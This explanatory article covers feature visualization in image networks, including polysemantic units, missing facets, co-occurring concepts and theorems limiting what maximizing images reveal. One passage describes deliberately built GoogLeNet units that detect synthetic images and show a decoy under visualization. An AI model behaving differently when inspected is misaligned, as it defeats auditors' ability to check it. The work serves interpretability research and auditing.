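# Polysemantic units and correlated concepts that a single feature visualization hides

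## What a feature visualization is and the two ways it can mislead

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that activates one part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers use these images to find out what that part responds to. A program starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels to increase the part's activation. A person then describes the result, for instance as "cat faces" or "golf balls".

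In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace the idea to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording the firing of cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for edges at a certain angle, and they took this preference as evidence of the cell's function. With an artificial network, the experimenter doesn't have to guess which images to try, because calculus shows how to change an image to make a unit respond more strongly.

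### Units and activations

An image network turns pixels into numbers, and those numbers into further numbers, layer by layer. A unit is any part of the network that outputs one number for a given input, and that number is the unit's activation. A single neuron is a unit that responds to one pattern at one position in the image. Many image networks have copies of the same neuron at every position. Together these copies form a channel, which also counts as a unit if their activations are added up or averaged. The score for an output class such as "bell pepper" is a unit too, as is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill* about the image classifier GoogLeNet, uses channels for most of its pictures.

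The image depends on which number the search maximizes. A class has a raw score and also a probability, which the network computes from the raw scores of all classes. Lowering the scores of other classes raises the probability of "bell pepper", so a search for high probability may mostly suppress the alternatives. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing raw scores gave better images. But raw scores also have a drawback, which Nguyen and colleagues illustrate with two kinds of antelope. An image with a very high score for "hartebeest" is likely to score high for "impala" too, and may not show what is peculiar to the hartebeest unit.

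### One run of activation maximization

Activation maximization is the search for the input that gives a unit its highest activation. One can search among existing photographs, and a photograph picked in this way is a dataset example. A feature visualization comes from building the image instead:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,f(x) - R(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ is the unit's activation on it, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $x^*$ is the image that maximizes $f(x) - R(x)$. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced this optimization problem in 2009 and used hardly any penalty.

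Nobody can solve this equation directly, because $f$ runs through the whole network and has many local peaks. Gradient ascent climbs one of them. For each pixel the program works out how much the activation and the penalty would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and then it moves all pixels a small step in the direction that pays:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

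$\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the size of the step. Training a network uses much the same calculation, but changes the weights instead of the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the technique applies to any network where you can compute these gradients.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, describes a run in enough detail to follow. His network is ResNet-18, an image classifier that he adapted to ten classes of photographs, and his unit is a direction in its last layers that goes with the class "golf ball". The run has these steps:

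1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Pad the image with a grey border, shift it by a few pixels at random, rescale and rotate it a little, and crop the centre to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Pass the result through the network and read off the unit's activation.
4. Subtract two penalties, one on large pixel values and one on total variation.
5. Compute the gradient, move the image one step uphill, and go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

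Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. To compute it, one squares each pixel's differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, adds the two squares and takes the square root, then sums the results over the image. It is zero for a plain grey image and high for random noise. Flovik shows three moments of the run: only noise at the start, some circular shapes later, and the texture of a golf ball at the end.

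### Why the search needs constraints

Without the penalties and the random shifts, the search usually produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output in CaffeNet, an older image classifier. Their unconstrained image excites the unit strongly, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a human sees only fine-grained speckle. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of this noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and describes the rest as not well understood. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They show something real about the network, but hardly anything about how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs.

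Researchers have tried many constraints, most of which belong to one of three families. *Frequency penalties* reduce the speckle directly, either through a penalty term such as total variation or by blurring the image slightly at every step. They also weaken sharp edges that the unit may respond to. Flovik's second step is meant to provide *robustness to small transformations*. A random shift or rotation disrupts any pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place, so the search favours patterns that still work afterward.

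*Learned image priors* are the strongest constraint. Here a second network, which has learned from photographs what images look like, draws the picture. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator $G$ that turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into an image. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \,[\,f(G(h)) - R(h)\,]$$

Every candidate is now an image the generator can produce, so the results have far more natural colours and shapes. A recent variant, *DEXTER* (2025), optimizes the text prompt given to the image generator Stable Diffusion and leaves the generator itself unchanged. However, *Feature Visualization* places the constraints on a scale from weak to strong and warns that at the strong end it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the prior.

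*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes explaining a unit by a whole distribution of images, proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the density of natural images. This distribution gives extra weight to natural images that excite the unit, and $\beta$ sets how much. Taking logarithms shows that its highest point is the image that maximizes $f(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. This is the formula for activation maximization with $R(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$. On this reading, a penalty amounts to an assumption about which images are common, and a feature visualization is one peak of a distribution that may well have others.

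### Facets and polysemantic units

A facet is one distinct kind of input that excites a unit. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016) gives the example of the output unit for "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of fruit and vegetables and to a shop seen from the street. These images look very different, but both show grocery stores, so a unit with facets like these still has one meaning. A unit that responds to both red and green peppers is a simpler example.

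A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, also requires that changing a neuron's activation change what the model does with each of the concepts. The strong responses are enough if the goal is only to say what a unit responds to.

It is sometimes hard to tell several facets of one concept from several concepts. A rough test is whether a short description covers all the facets without covering much else. "Bell peppers" does this for red and green peppers, but cats and cars need a list. The test depends on the vocabulary of whoever applies it, and Barez and colleagues stress that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. Some units that look polysemantic may therefore respond to a single concept that nobody has named.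 Even then, an analyst who describes such a unit as "cats" has left out the cars.

The usual explanation for why unrelated concepts share a unit is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. For example, a network with two units can represent three concepts as directions in the plane that the units span, say at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. The second unit then has an activation of 0.5 for both the first and second concepts, even if they are unrelated. With hundreds of units, a great many directions can be almost at right angles to one another, so the concepts interfere only slightly, and even less if each is rare. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, not an established fact. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic units can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give every concept its own.

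### A missing facet and a co-occurring concept

Both failures can happen even when the optimization has worked. The image is readable and excites the unit, but the description someone infers from it is wrong.

First, a feature visualization can miss a facet, which is one of the kinds of input that excite a neuron. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. If an analyst sees a single image containing only a cat and describes the neuron as responding to "cat faces", the description is true but leaves out cars.

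In the second failure, an analyst mistakes a co-occurring concept for the one a unit tracks because the two often appear together. Suppose a unit tracks tree branches. Many photographs of branches also contain birds, so a generator trained on them may draw a bird on the branch. The analyst then labels the unit "birds", even though a bird in an empty sky does not excite it. Nguyen and colleagues raise this problem for real photographs, and a strong image prior can carry it over into synthetic ones.

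A description that misses a facet leaves out some of the inputs that excite the unit. A description based on a co-occurring concept covers inputs that don't excite the unit, and it can also leave out some that do, as "birds" leaves out bare branches. The two errors need different evidence to correct them. A second image with a car in it would correct "cat faces", but a second image of another bird on another branch would only seem to confirm "birds". A randomization test, which checks that an explanation changes when the network's weights or training labels are randomized, detects neither error.

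*Feature Visualization* recommends optimization over a search through photographs, partly on the grounds that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested this by asking people which of two square patches, laid over an image, would change a unit's activation more. Feature visualizations helped them compared with no visualization, but dataset examples helped about as much, and the results for experts were similar. These results are averages for one widely used method, so some visualizations may still isolate a cause very well, but the results don't justify assuming that any particular one does.

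### Auditing a model by its units

Someone who audits a model by its units relies on the units' descriptions to decide which ones to watch, trust or switch off. Flovik describes a unit he calls the "Tower Feature", whose strongest dataset examples are churches and petrol pumps with a tower-like shape. When he suppressed it, accuracy on petrol pumps fell while accuracy on churches hardly changed, apparently because the network has other ways to recognize a church. An auditor who had seen only the churches and labelled the unit "church towers" would have expected the opposite. When a description instead names a concept that only co-occurs with what the unit responds to, the auditor wrongly believes that the model has a detector for that concept and may build a monitor on it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using such methods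 for AI safety.

Later work often uses units other than neurons, largely because neurons can be polysemantic. The most common are the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a layer with activations $h$, the autoencoder learns a dictionary $D$ and computes coefficients $z$, most of them zero, such that $h \approx Dz$. It is trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Each coefficient has one value per input, so it counts as a unit. Barez and colleagues report that many of these features come much closer to having a single meaning than neurons do. Flovik's golf-ball and tower units are both sparse autoencoder features. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends feature visualization by optimization to features inside diffusion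 models, which generate images.

Researchers still use neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that neurons in the feed-forward layers of language models describe the computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds its units from small groups of neurons that are active together. In its experiments on three families of language models, these groups were better than autoencoder features for steering model behavior.

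Better units should reduce the problem of missing facets, at least when the facets are unrelated, but they help much less with co-occurring concepts. Even if a unit tracks only branches, an image generator whose training images rarely show a branch without a bird can still add a bird to the picture.

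## Why one optimized image shows one facet of a polysemantic unit

If cats raise a unit's activation to 10 and cars raise it to 8, activation maximization produces a cat when it works well, no matter how often cars activate the unit in practice. A toy unit with two inputs is enough to show this, and it also shows why repeating the search or looking at the photographs with the highest activations may not reveal the cars.

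### A toy unit for cats and cars

Let $c$ be the amount of cat face in an image and $v$ the amount of car front. Neither can be negative, and $c + v$ is at most 1 because the two compete for space. Suppose first that the unit adds up what it finds:

$$f = 10c + 8v$$

From a faint random start, gradient ascent increases both amounts until the image is full. After that, adding more cat requires removing some car. Replacing a small amount $\delta$ of car with cat changes the activation by $10\delta - 8\delta = 2\delta$, so the search continues until no car remains and ends at a pure cat with an activation of 10. Even a search that starts from a perfect picture of a car ends there, because replacing car with cat still raises the activation at every step. Restarting the search from different images therefore never reveals the car.

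Now suppose the unit responds to whichever of the two is stronger:

$$f = \max(10c,\ 8v)$$

Here the car has its own peak. Where $8v$ exceeds $10c$, adding a little more cat doesn't change the activation, so the search adds car until it reaches a pure car with an activation of 8. Which peak the search reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose each run starts with small values of $c$ and $v$, drawn independently and uniformly from the same range. The run goes to the car if $c < 0.8v$. This region is a triangle that covers $0.8/2 = 0.4$ of the square of possible starts, so 40% of runs end at the car.

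Restarts would then reveal the car to an analyst who looked at every result. With nine runs, the chance that at least one reaches the car is $1 - 0.6^9$, or about 99%. But it is natural to keep only the run with the highest activation, and that run shows the car only if all nine runs end there. The chance of that is $0.4^9$, or about 0.03%.

One optimized image can miss most of a unit's strong responses. Suppose that 1% of photographs show a cat face and 4% show a car front, each at full strength and never together. In a set of 100,000 photographs, the 1,000 cats each produce an activation of 10 and the 4,000 cars each produce an activation of 8, under either formula. Cars account for 80% of the activations above 7, but if the analyst sorts the photographs by activation, the first 1,000 are all cats. These top dataset examples match the optimized image, so the description "cat faces" looks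 well confirmed even though it leaves out the cars.

In practice, some photographs of small or blurred cats activate the unit less than the best photographs of cars, so a long enough list of top photographs would include a few cars. A short list may still miss a facet, as *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) shows for a unit in the fifth convolutional layer of an image classifier. The nine photographs that excite it most all show human faces, but the unit also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion. These are facets of one concept, so "faces" is a better label than "human faces". For another unit in the same network, the top nine photographs contained no flowers although the unit responded to them, but the optimized images partly showed this response, so the two methods don't always miss the same facet.

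### Neurons that mix unrelated things

The neuron in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The cars appear in a set of images optimized to differ from one another. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on how to read a network's computations from its weights, discusses the same neuron, so the two articles provide only one case. *Zoom In* says the neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, but doesn't mention foxes. Even for a neuron that specialists have studied closely, it is hard to know when the list of facets is complete.

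Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the neuron responds to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. The visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and they see nothing common to all of these, though they could have missed a shared feature that nobody has named. They also argue that such neurons make it hard to study how the parts of a network work together. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which an analyst cannot consider one at a time.

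The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows a less clear case, a neuron that reacts to both turtle shells and fretted instruments. It sits among detectors for complex textures, so a similar pattern of lines might explain both responses. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists several studies of image networks in which some neurons seem to fire on unrelated concepts. It also cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. The cat-and-car neuron is therefore not an isolated case, but these reports don't show what share of units in a given network are like it.

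### When every start gives the same image

Restarts were part of the method from the beginning. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) started each unit's search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts gave roughly the same pattern and similar maximum activations. They concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units in these networks tended to have a single peak.

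A unit with a single peak can still have more than one facet. The toy unit $10c + 8v$ has one peak but responds strongly to two unrelated things, and every restart would produce the cat. Erhan and colleagues' finding also may not carry over to the higher layers of a large image classifier, because they used small networks and small images. Their images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels, and a patch that small can hardly fit a cat or a car.

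In a further test, they fed each unit's optimal pattern to all the other units. Most patterns excited mainly the unit they came from. But for each unit, the test used only patterns that were optimal for some other unit, so it would reveal the toy unit's response to cars only if a neighbouring unit had a car as its best image.

Nguyen cites the result on restarts and reports a more striking example from CaffeNet. One unit in the first fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from the whole image, fires for photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. Nguyen started the search from averages of photographs that excite the unit. These starting images showed quite different things, such as human faces or automobiles, but the search always converged to much the same image, something like a turtle with goggles.

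The output units for classes behaved more like $\max(10c, 8v)$. Nguyen took two photographs of one class from different facets, for example large ostrich heads against a blue sky and distant ostriches on a plain, and mixed them in varying proportions. Searches that started from the mixtures mostly ended at one facet or the other. There were exceptions, such as the search for "bell pepper", which produced a whole pepper even when it started from a stuffed or cut-open one. Nguyen suggests that whole peppers may be so common that far more starting points lead to them, or that the network never learned to connect the stuffing with peppers, in which case there would be no stuffed-pepper facet to find. An analyst can't tell which explanation is right just because a restart doesn't show stuffed peppers.

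Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, argue that random starts and random sampling underestimate the variety of images that excite even fairly low-level units. In their view, we can learn more about a unit's function from the set of images that strongly excite it than from the one image that excites it most. The toy unit supports this view, since most of the images that strongly excite it show cars.

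### Blends that match no real input

The turtle with goggles belongs to a different outcome, in which one image contains several facets merged into something that does not exist. A small change to the toy unit produces it. Suppose the first traces of a cat count for more than the last ones, and likewise for cars:

$$f = 10\sqrt{c} + 8\sqrt{v}$$

A pure cat image still gives an activation of 10 and a pure car image gives 8, but the maximum is now $\sqrt{164} \approx 12.8$, at $c = 100/164 \approx 0.61$ and $v \approx 0.39$. The optimized image is therefore about three-fifths cat and two-fifths car. If no photograph contains both, none looks like this image or activates the unit as strongly.

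Nguyen proposes another way for blends to arise. The objective doesn't specify which facet to draw, so different areas of the image may develop into fragments of different facets. For "bell pepper", the result can be an image that combines parts of a red and a green pepper. This seems especially likely when the objective sums a channel's activations over all positions, because a cat in one corner and a car in another both add to the sum.

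A blend hints that the unit has more than one facet, but it can also make the facets look like a single concept when they aren't. Nguyen considers the description "something underwater" for the turtle unit, which fits turtles, divers and sharks but not bells or trucks. Nguyen also hypothesizes that the unit responds to a circular outline, vaguely like goggles, which many of the photographs contain. Two methods for marking the pixels responsible for an activation didn't resolve the question, and Nguyen concludes that it is unclear what the unit detects.

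Blends become common near the end of GoogLeNet. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes layer 5b's images as "mostly nonsensical collages" and states that identifying their subjects usually requires both diverse visualizations and dataset examples. An impossible image can still be informative. Olah and colleagues show a visualization that blends views of a dog head into a geometry no real dog could have, and the dataset examples confirm that the unit responds to dog heads.

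### What the maximum and minimum leave open

The toy units are special cases of a general result. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove that the maximum and minimum of a function do not let anyone reliably predict its other values. They treat a feature visualization as a summary of the unit $f$:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max})$$

The summary $\Phi(f)$ contains the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. This favors the method, since a real search may find neither extreme. A decoder $D$ is any rule that uses this summary to predict the unit's activation on every image. It could be a program or a person who looks at the pictures. The error $\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty$ is the largest gap between the predicted and true activations on any image.

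Proposition 1 says that some decoder achieves, for every function $f$,

$$\|f - D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The decoder that does this ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between the unit's lowest and highest activations. For a toy unit that ranges from 0 to 10, it always predicts 5, so its error is never more than 5.

Theorem 1 says that no decoder can promise better. Take any decoder $D$ and any $f$ from one of several classes of functions, including neural networks. The same class then contains another function $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

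$$\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof needs only two simple functions. Imagine an image with a single pixel, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and two units that both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1. One stays at its minimum until the brightness reaches one half and then climbs in a straight line. The other climbs at once, reaches its maximum at one half, and stays there. Their summaries are identical, but at one half the first unit is at its minimum and the second at its maximum. Whatever the decoder predicts for that image, it is wrong by at least half the range for one of the two. (The flat stretches leave the exact position of an extreme open, but a minute slope would fix it at almost no cost to the bound.)

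The cat-and-car unit, $\max(10c, 8v)$, also has such a partner in $10c$, a unit that responds only to cats. Both reach 10 for a pure cat and 0 for an image with neither. For a pure car, the cat-and-car unit reaches 8 and the cat unit stays at 0. An analyst who has only the two extreme images must predict the same car activation for both units, so the prediction is off by at least 4 for one of them.

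Predicting the exact activation may be too demanding, so Theorem 2 covers the easier task of determining whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. For most classes, even this is also impossible. For a car, the cat-and-car unit's activation is 8, which is above the midpoint, while the cat unit's is 0, which is below it.

Geirhos and colleagues then add assumptions about $f$ to see when prediction becomes possible:

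| Class of functions | What one knows about the unit | Can one predict $f(x)$, exactly or within any chosen error? | Can one tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Nothing | No | No |
| Neural network | It consists of matrix multiplications and simple functions of single numbers | No | No |
| Trained network | It also minimizes the expected loss on some distribution of data | No | No |
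| Lipschitz, known $L$ | Its activation changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in a pixel | No | Only for small $L$ |
| Piecewise affine | It is a weighted sum plus a constant on each of several regions | No | No |
| Monotonic | Brighter pixels never lower it, or never raise it | No | No |
| Convex | It never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | It is one weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
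| Affine, one input | It is a straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | It is the same for every image | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that for every function in the class, apart from a few special cases, the class contains another function that has the same summary and on which the decoder fails. Some predictions may still succeed. "Yes" is a much stronger claim because it covers every function in the class and every image.

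The rows near the bottom are the most surprising. Convexity reduces the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter, but it does not allow predictions of arbitrary accuracy. Even a weighted sum of two pixels can be ambiguous. Suppose one unit measures how bright the first pixel is and another measures how dark the second is. An image with a bright first pixel and a dark second one maximizes both units, and the reverse image minimizes both. But if both pixels are bright, the first unit is at its maximum and the second at its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues add that a penalty in the optimization might remove the ambiguity for affine units, so the result in this row depends on the search setup.

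### How far a worst-case theorem applies to trained networks

The theorem establishes that a misleading partner $f'$ exists, but not how often training produces one. The row for trained networks doesn't answer this either, because its proof uses training data chosen for the purpose, with images drawn uniformly at random and labels that fit the desired function. No one trains an image classifier on such data. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on photographs tends to produce units like $f$ or like $f'$, and they expect that answering this will first require solving large problems in learning theory.

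There is evidence that visualizations are more informative for many real units than in the worst case. Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people the maximizing and minimizing visualizations of a unit and asked which of two photographs excited it strongly, and people did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the theorem. A person's guesses may be right for one unit, but there is always another possible unit with the same visualizations for which they are wrong, and the person has no known way to tell in advance which of the two they are looking at. They also point out that the task was easy, because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. A car with an activation of 8 would probably not have appeared in such a test of the toy unit, since the cats have higher activations.

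Both sides seem right about different things. If most trained units resemble the harmless $f$, people can do well on average without any guarantee for a particular unit. But an auditor who has to vouch for one unit is in a worse position than the average suggests, because trained networks do contain units with unrelated facets, such as the neuron in mixed4e.

The proof is also relevant to practical networks. Its functions are very simple, and in the one-pixel example the two units differ by half the range on average across brightness values. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, are piecewise affine, so the theorem covers a very common design. Geirhos and colleagues also constructed a misleading unit inside GoogLeNet. It follows the "feather" unit on photographs but shows a donut under feature visualization, because an added classifier recognizes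 synthetic images and switches between the two behaviors. When they manipulated every unit of the last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They built these units deliberately, so the result proves that such units can exist, but their frequency in ordinary networks remains unknown.

If simplicity makes prediction possible, people should find more linear units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet for which an earlier experiment had measured how well people could predict activations. They started the search from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units with smaller turns at the beginning of the search were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But a second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, had practically no correlation with interpretability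 (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

Examining more peaks doesn't remove the difficulty in principle. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theorems extend to the top dataset examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near those points. In the toy dataset, an analyst would have to look past the thousandth photograph to find the first car.

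## How a co-occurring concept takes the place of the one a unit tracks

For example, a unit might respond to balls, with an activation of 10 for any image that shows a ball and 0 for any image that doesn't, whether or not there is a dog. In one collection of photographs, 1,000 show a ball, and 900 of those also show a dog, because people like to photograph dogs at play. Another 9,000 show a dog and no ball. An analyst who describes this unit as "dogs" has mistaken a co-occurring concept for the one the unit tracks.

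The description can come to include the dog in four ways. One of them, learned dependence, involves a slightly different unit, whose activation does rise when a dog is present.

| Where the dog comes from | Does a dog raise the activation? | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: most photographs with a high activation happen to contain a dog | No | Dogs fill the top photographs but don't appear in an image optimized from noise under weak constraints |
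| Learned dependence: training made the unit respond to dogs as well as balls | Yes | A dog appears even from noise under weak constraints, and removing the dog from a photograph lowers the activation |
| Image prior or starting image: the search draws or keeps a dog that has no effect on the unit | No | With another generator or starting image the dog disappears and the activation stays about the same |
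| Viewer: the image shows both, and whoever describes it names the dog | No | A second viewer, or the same viewer with the dog covered up, gives a different description |

More than one of these can contribute to the same mistake.

### Top photographs that share a dog

All 1,000 ball photographs tie at an activation of 10, so the top nine are in effect a random draw from them. On average, 8.1 of the nine contain a dog. The chance that all nine do is $0.9^9$, or about 39%, and the chance that at least eight do is about 77%. If all nine show both a ball and a dog, the analyst can't tell from them which of the two the unit tracks. The analyst would need 29 photographs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ball without a dog. The 9,000 photographs that would rule out "dogs" outright all have an activation of 0, so they rank below every ball photograph.

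In recent networks, the co-occurring concept is often harder to notice than a separate object such as a dog. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of sparse autoencoder features in image encoders that are active in the same regions of nearly identical sets of images but track different properties. In one pair, the first feature tracked whether a pattern was present and the second tracked how dense it was. Texture and color can be just as hard to separate when they belong to the same patch of plumage.

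They also measured how much the top images reveal about a feature. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was given evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. On three datasets of bird species and car models, it was right 61% to 67% of the time when given the top images, depending on the dataset and encoder. Adding images with low activations raised this to between 68% and 73%. On ImageNet, which has coarser categories, the top images alone gave 72% to 75%. Some features are hard to recognize at all, so not every wrong answer comes from a co-occurring concept, but the lower scores on finely divided categories are consistent with co-occurring concepts causing some of the errors.

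Gu and colleagues add that images with low activations cannot directly separate features that are confounded in this way. The ball unit suggests why they still help. Suppose the collection has 100,000 photographs, and one in eleven of the 99,000 without a ball shows a dog. Nine of those 99,000 picked at random include at least one dog with a probability of $1 - (10/11)^9$, or about 58%, so the analyst often happens to get a photograph that rules out "dogs".

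### The claim that optimization isolates causes

*Feature Visualization* proposes optimization as the way to resolve this ambiguity, using four channels of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a as examples. For each channel, it shows photographs beside an optimized image and gives two possible descriptions: baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, buildings or sky. Buildings and sky are separate things, but in the other three pairs the second description names a part or property of the first.

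The reasoning behind the claim is easy to follow with the ball unit. Let $b$ be the amount of ball in an image and $d$ the amount of dog. Then

$$f = 10b, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = 10, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial d} = 0$$

When gradient ascent starts from a noise image, each step adds features of a ball, and nothing pushes the image toward a dog. The calculation never uses the photographs, so it doesn't matter that 90% of the ball photographs contain dogs. The claim is therefore sound for errors that come from selection, provided the constraints on the image are weak.

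This is an argument with four illustrations, though, and it doesn't show how often real visualizations let a person find the cause. Participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* did about as well with photographs as with visualizations.

The claim also concerns only what in the image causes the unit to activate. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that feature visualization cannot establish whether that activation affects the network's output. For example, a ball may reliably activate a unit that has little influence on the output.

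### Dumbbells drawn with arms

The best-known case of a co-occurring concept in a feature visualization comes from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post that optimized images for the classes of an image classifier to check whether it had learned the right features. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but every dumbbell had a muscular arm holding it, so the arm was not an accident of which images were selected.

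The post describes a search that starts from noise and constrains only simple statistics, for example by requiring neighboring pixels to be correlated. Such constraints contain no information about arms, so the arms almost certainly come from the network. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm. If so, the picture represents the unit accurately, but the label an analyst would expect to give the unit is wrong.

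Simple algebra shows why training can leave such a dependence in place. Let $b$ now be the amount of dumbbell and $a$ the amount of arm, and suppose the two are equal in every training photograph. The units $10b$, $10a$ and $5a + 5b$ then have the same activation on each photograph, so the training data doesn't favor the first over the others. Photographs of arms without dumbbells would count against $10a$, since the network must not classify them as dumbbells. But the unit may still depend partly on arms, as long as another class gets a higher score on those photographs.

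In such a case, optimization cannot separate the dumbbell from the arm, because both raise the activation. The image also does not show how much each contributes. The arm might account for a twentieth of the activation or half of it, and the post reports no test on a photograph of a dumbbell lying on the floor.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a unit's activation is $10b + 3d$, where $b$ and $d$ again stand for ball and dog. If the two compete for space in the image, the search produces only a ball, just as it produced only a cat for $10c + 8v$. If there is room for both, the dog appears too.

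Nguyen and colleagues describe a case with stronger evidence. They searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". Every image showed branches or trees, and none showed a bird. They also edited a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network had captioned correctly, to erase the bird. The caption still mentioned a bird, so in this one photograph the branch was enough to produce that word. They couldn't tell whether the bias lay in the part of the network that processes images or in the part that writes sentences.

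Top photographs can't show whether a detector uses a concept to recognize an object or the two just often appear together. *BlueGlass* (2025) examined an object detector and found a sparse autoencoder feature whose top examples contain hands. The paper suggests that the detector may sometimes use a hand as a shortcut for recognizing an object. That may well be true, but people often photograph small objects in someone's hand, so the same examples would turn up even if the detector recognized the objects without the hand.

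A concept can accompany a class very often without much affecting the network's answer. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, measured this for features in three image encoders. They ranked the features that feed into a class first by how often each one is active together with the class, and then by that frequency multiplied by the strength of the connecting weights. They then switched off the top ten features in each ranking by replacing their activations with the average, and recorded the accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes.

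For CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.50 with the ranking by frequency alone, and to 0.22 with the ranking that included the weights. The order was the same for the other two encoders, but the gaps were smaller. Switching off ten random features changed accuracy by up to 0.06, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two rankings for CLIP is much larger. Chen and colleagues use the mismatch between frequency and weights to search for shortcuts automatically.

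### A dog from the prior or the starting image

Even if the unit has learned nothing about dogs, the search can add one. Suppose the search maximizes the activation plus the logarithm of the image's probability, $f(x) + \log p(x)$. For simplicity, let there be a single picture of each kind, with a probability proportional to the number of photographs of that kind. If we count from the probability of a ball alone, the scores are:

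- ball alone: $10 + \ln 1 = 10$
- ball with dog: $10 + \ln 9 \approx 12.2$
- dog alone: $0 + \ln 90 \approx 4.5$

The ball with the dog scores higher than the ball alone by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, although both excite the unit equally. Giving the prior a smaller weight $\lambda$ shrinks this advantage to $2.2\lambda$, but the ball with the dog still scores higher for any positive $\lambda$. If the dog hid part of the ball and so reduced the activation by 1, the ball alone would score higher for any $\lambda$ below about 0.45.

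With real images, the probability of a ball with a dog is spread over many different pictures, so a particular one need not be nine times as likely as a particular picture of a ball alone. The figure of 2.2 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real generator.

The difficulty is clearer in samples from the distribution Zhou and colleagues propose, which is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$. Among the samples with a ball, 90% also contain a dog. Increasing $\beta$ to emphasize the unit more doesn't change this, because all images with a ball have the same activation.

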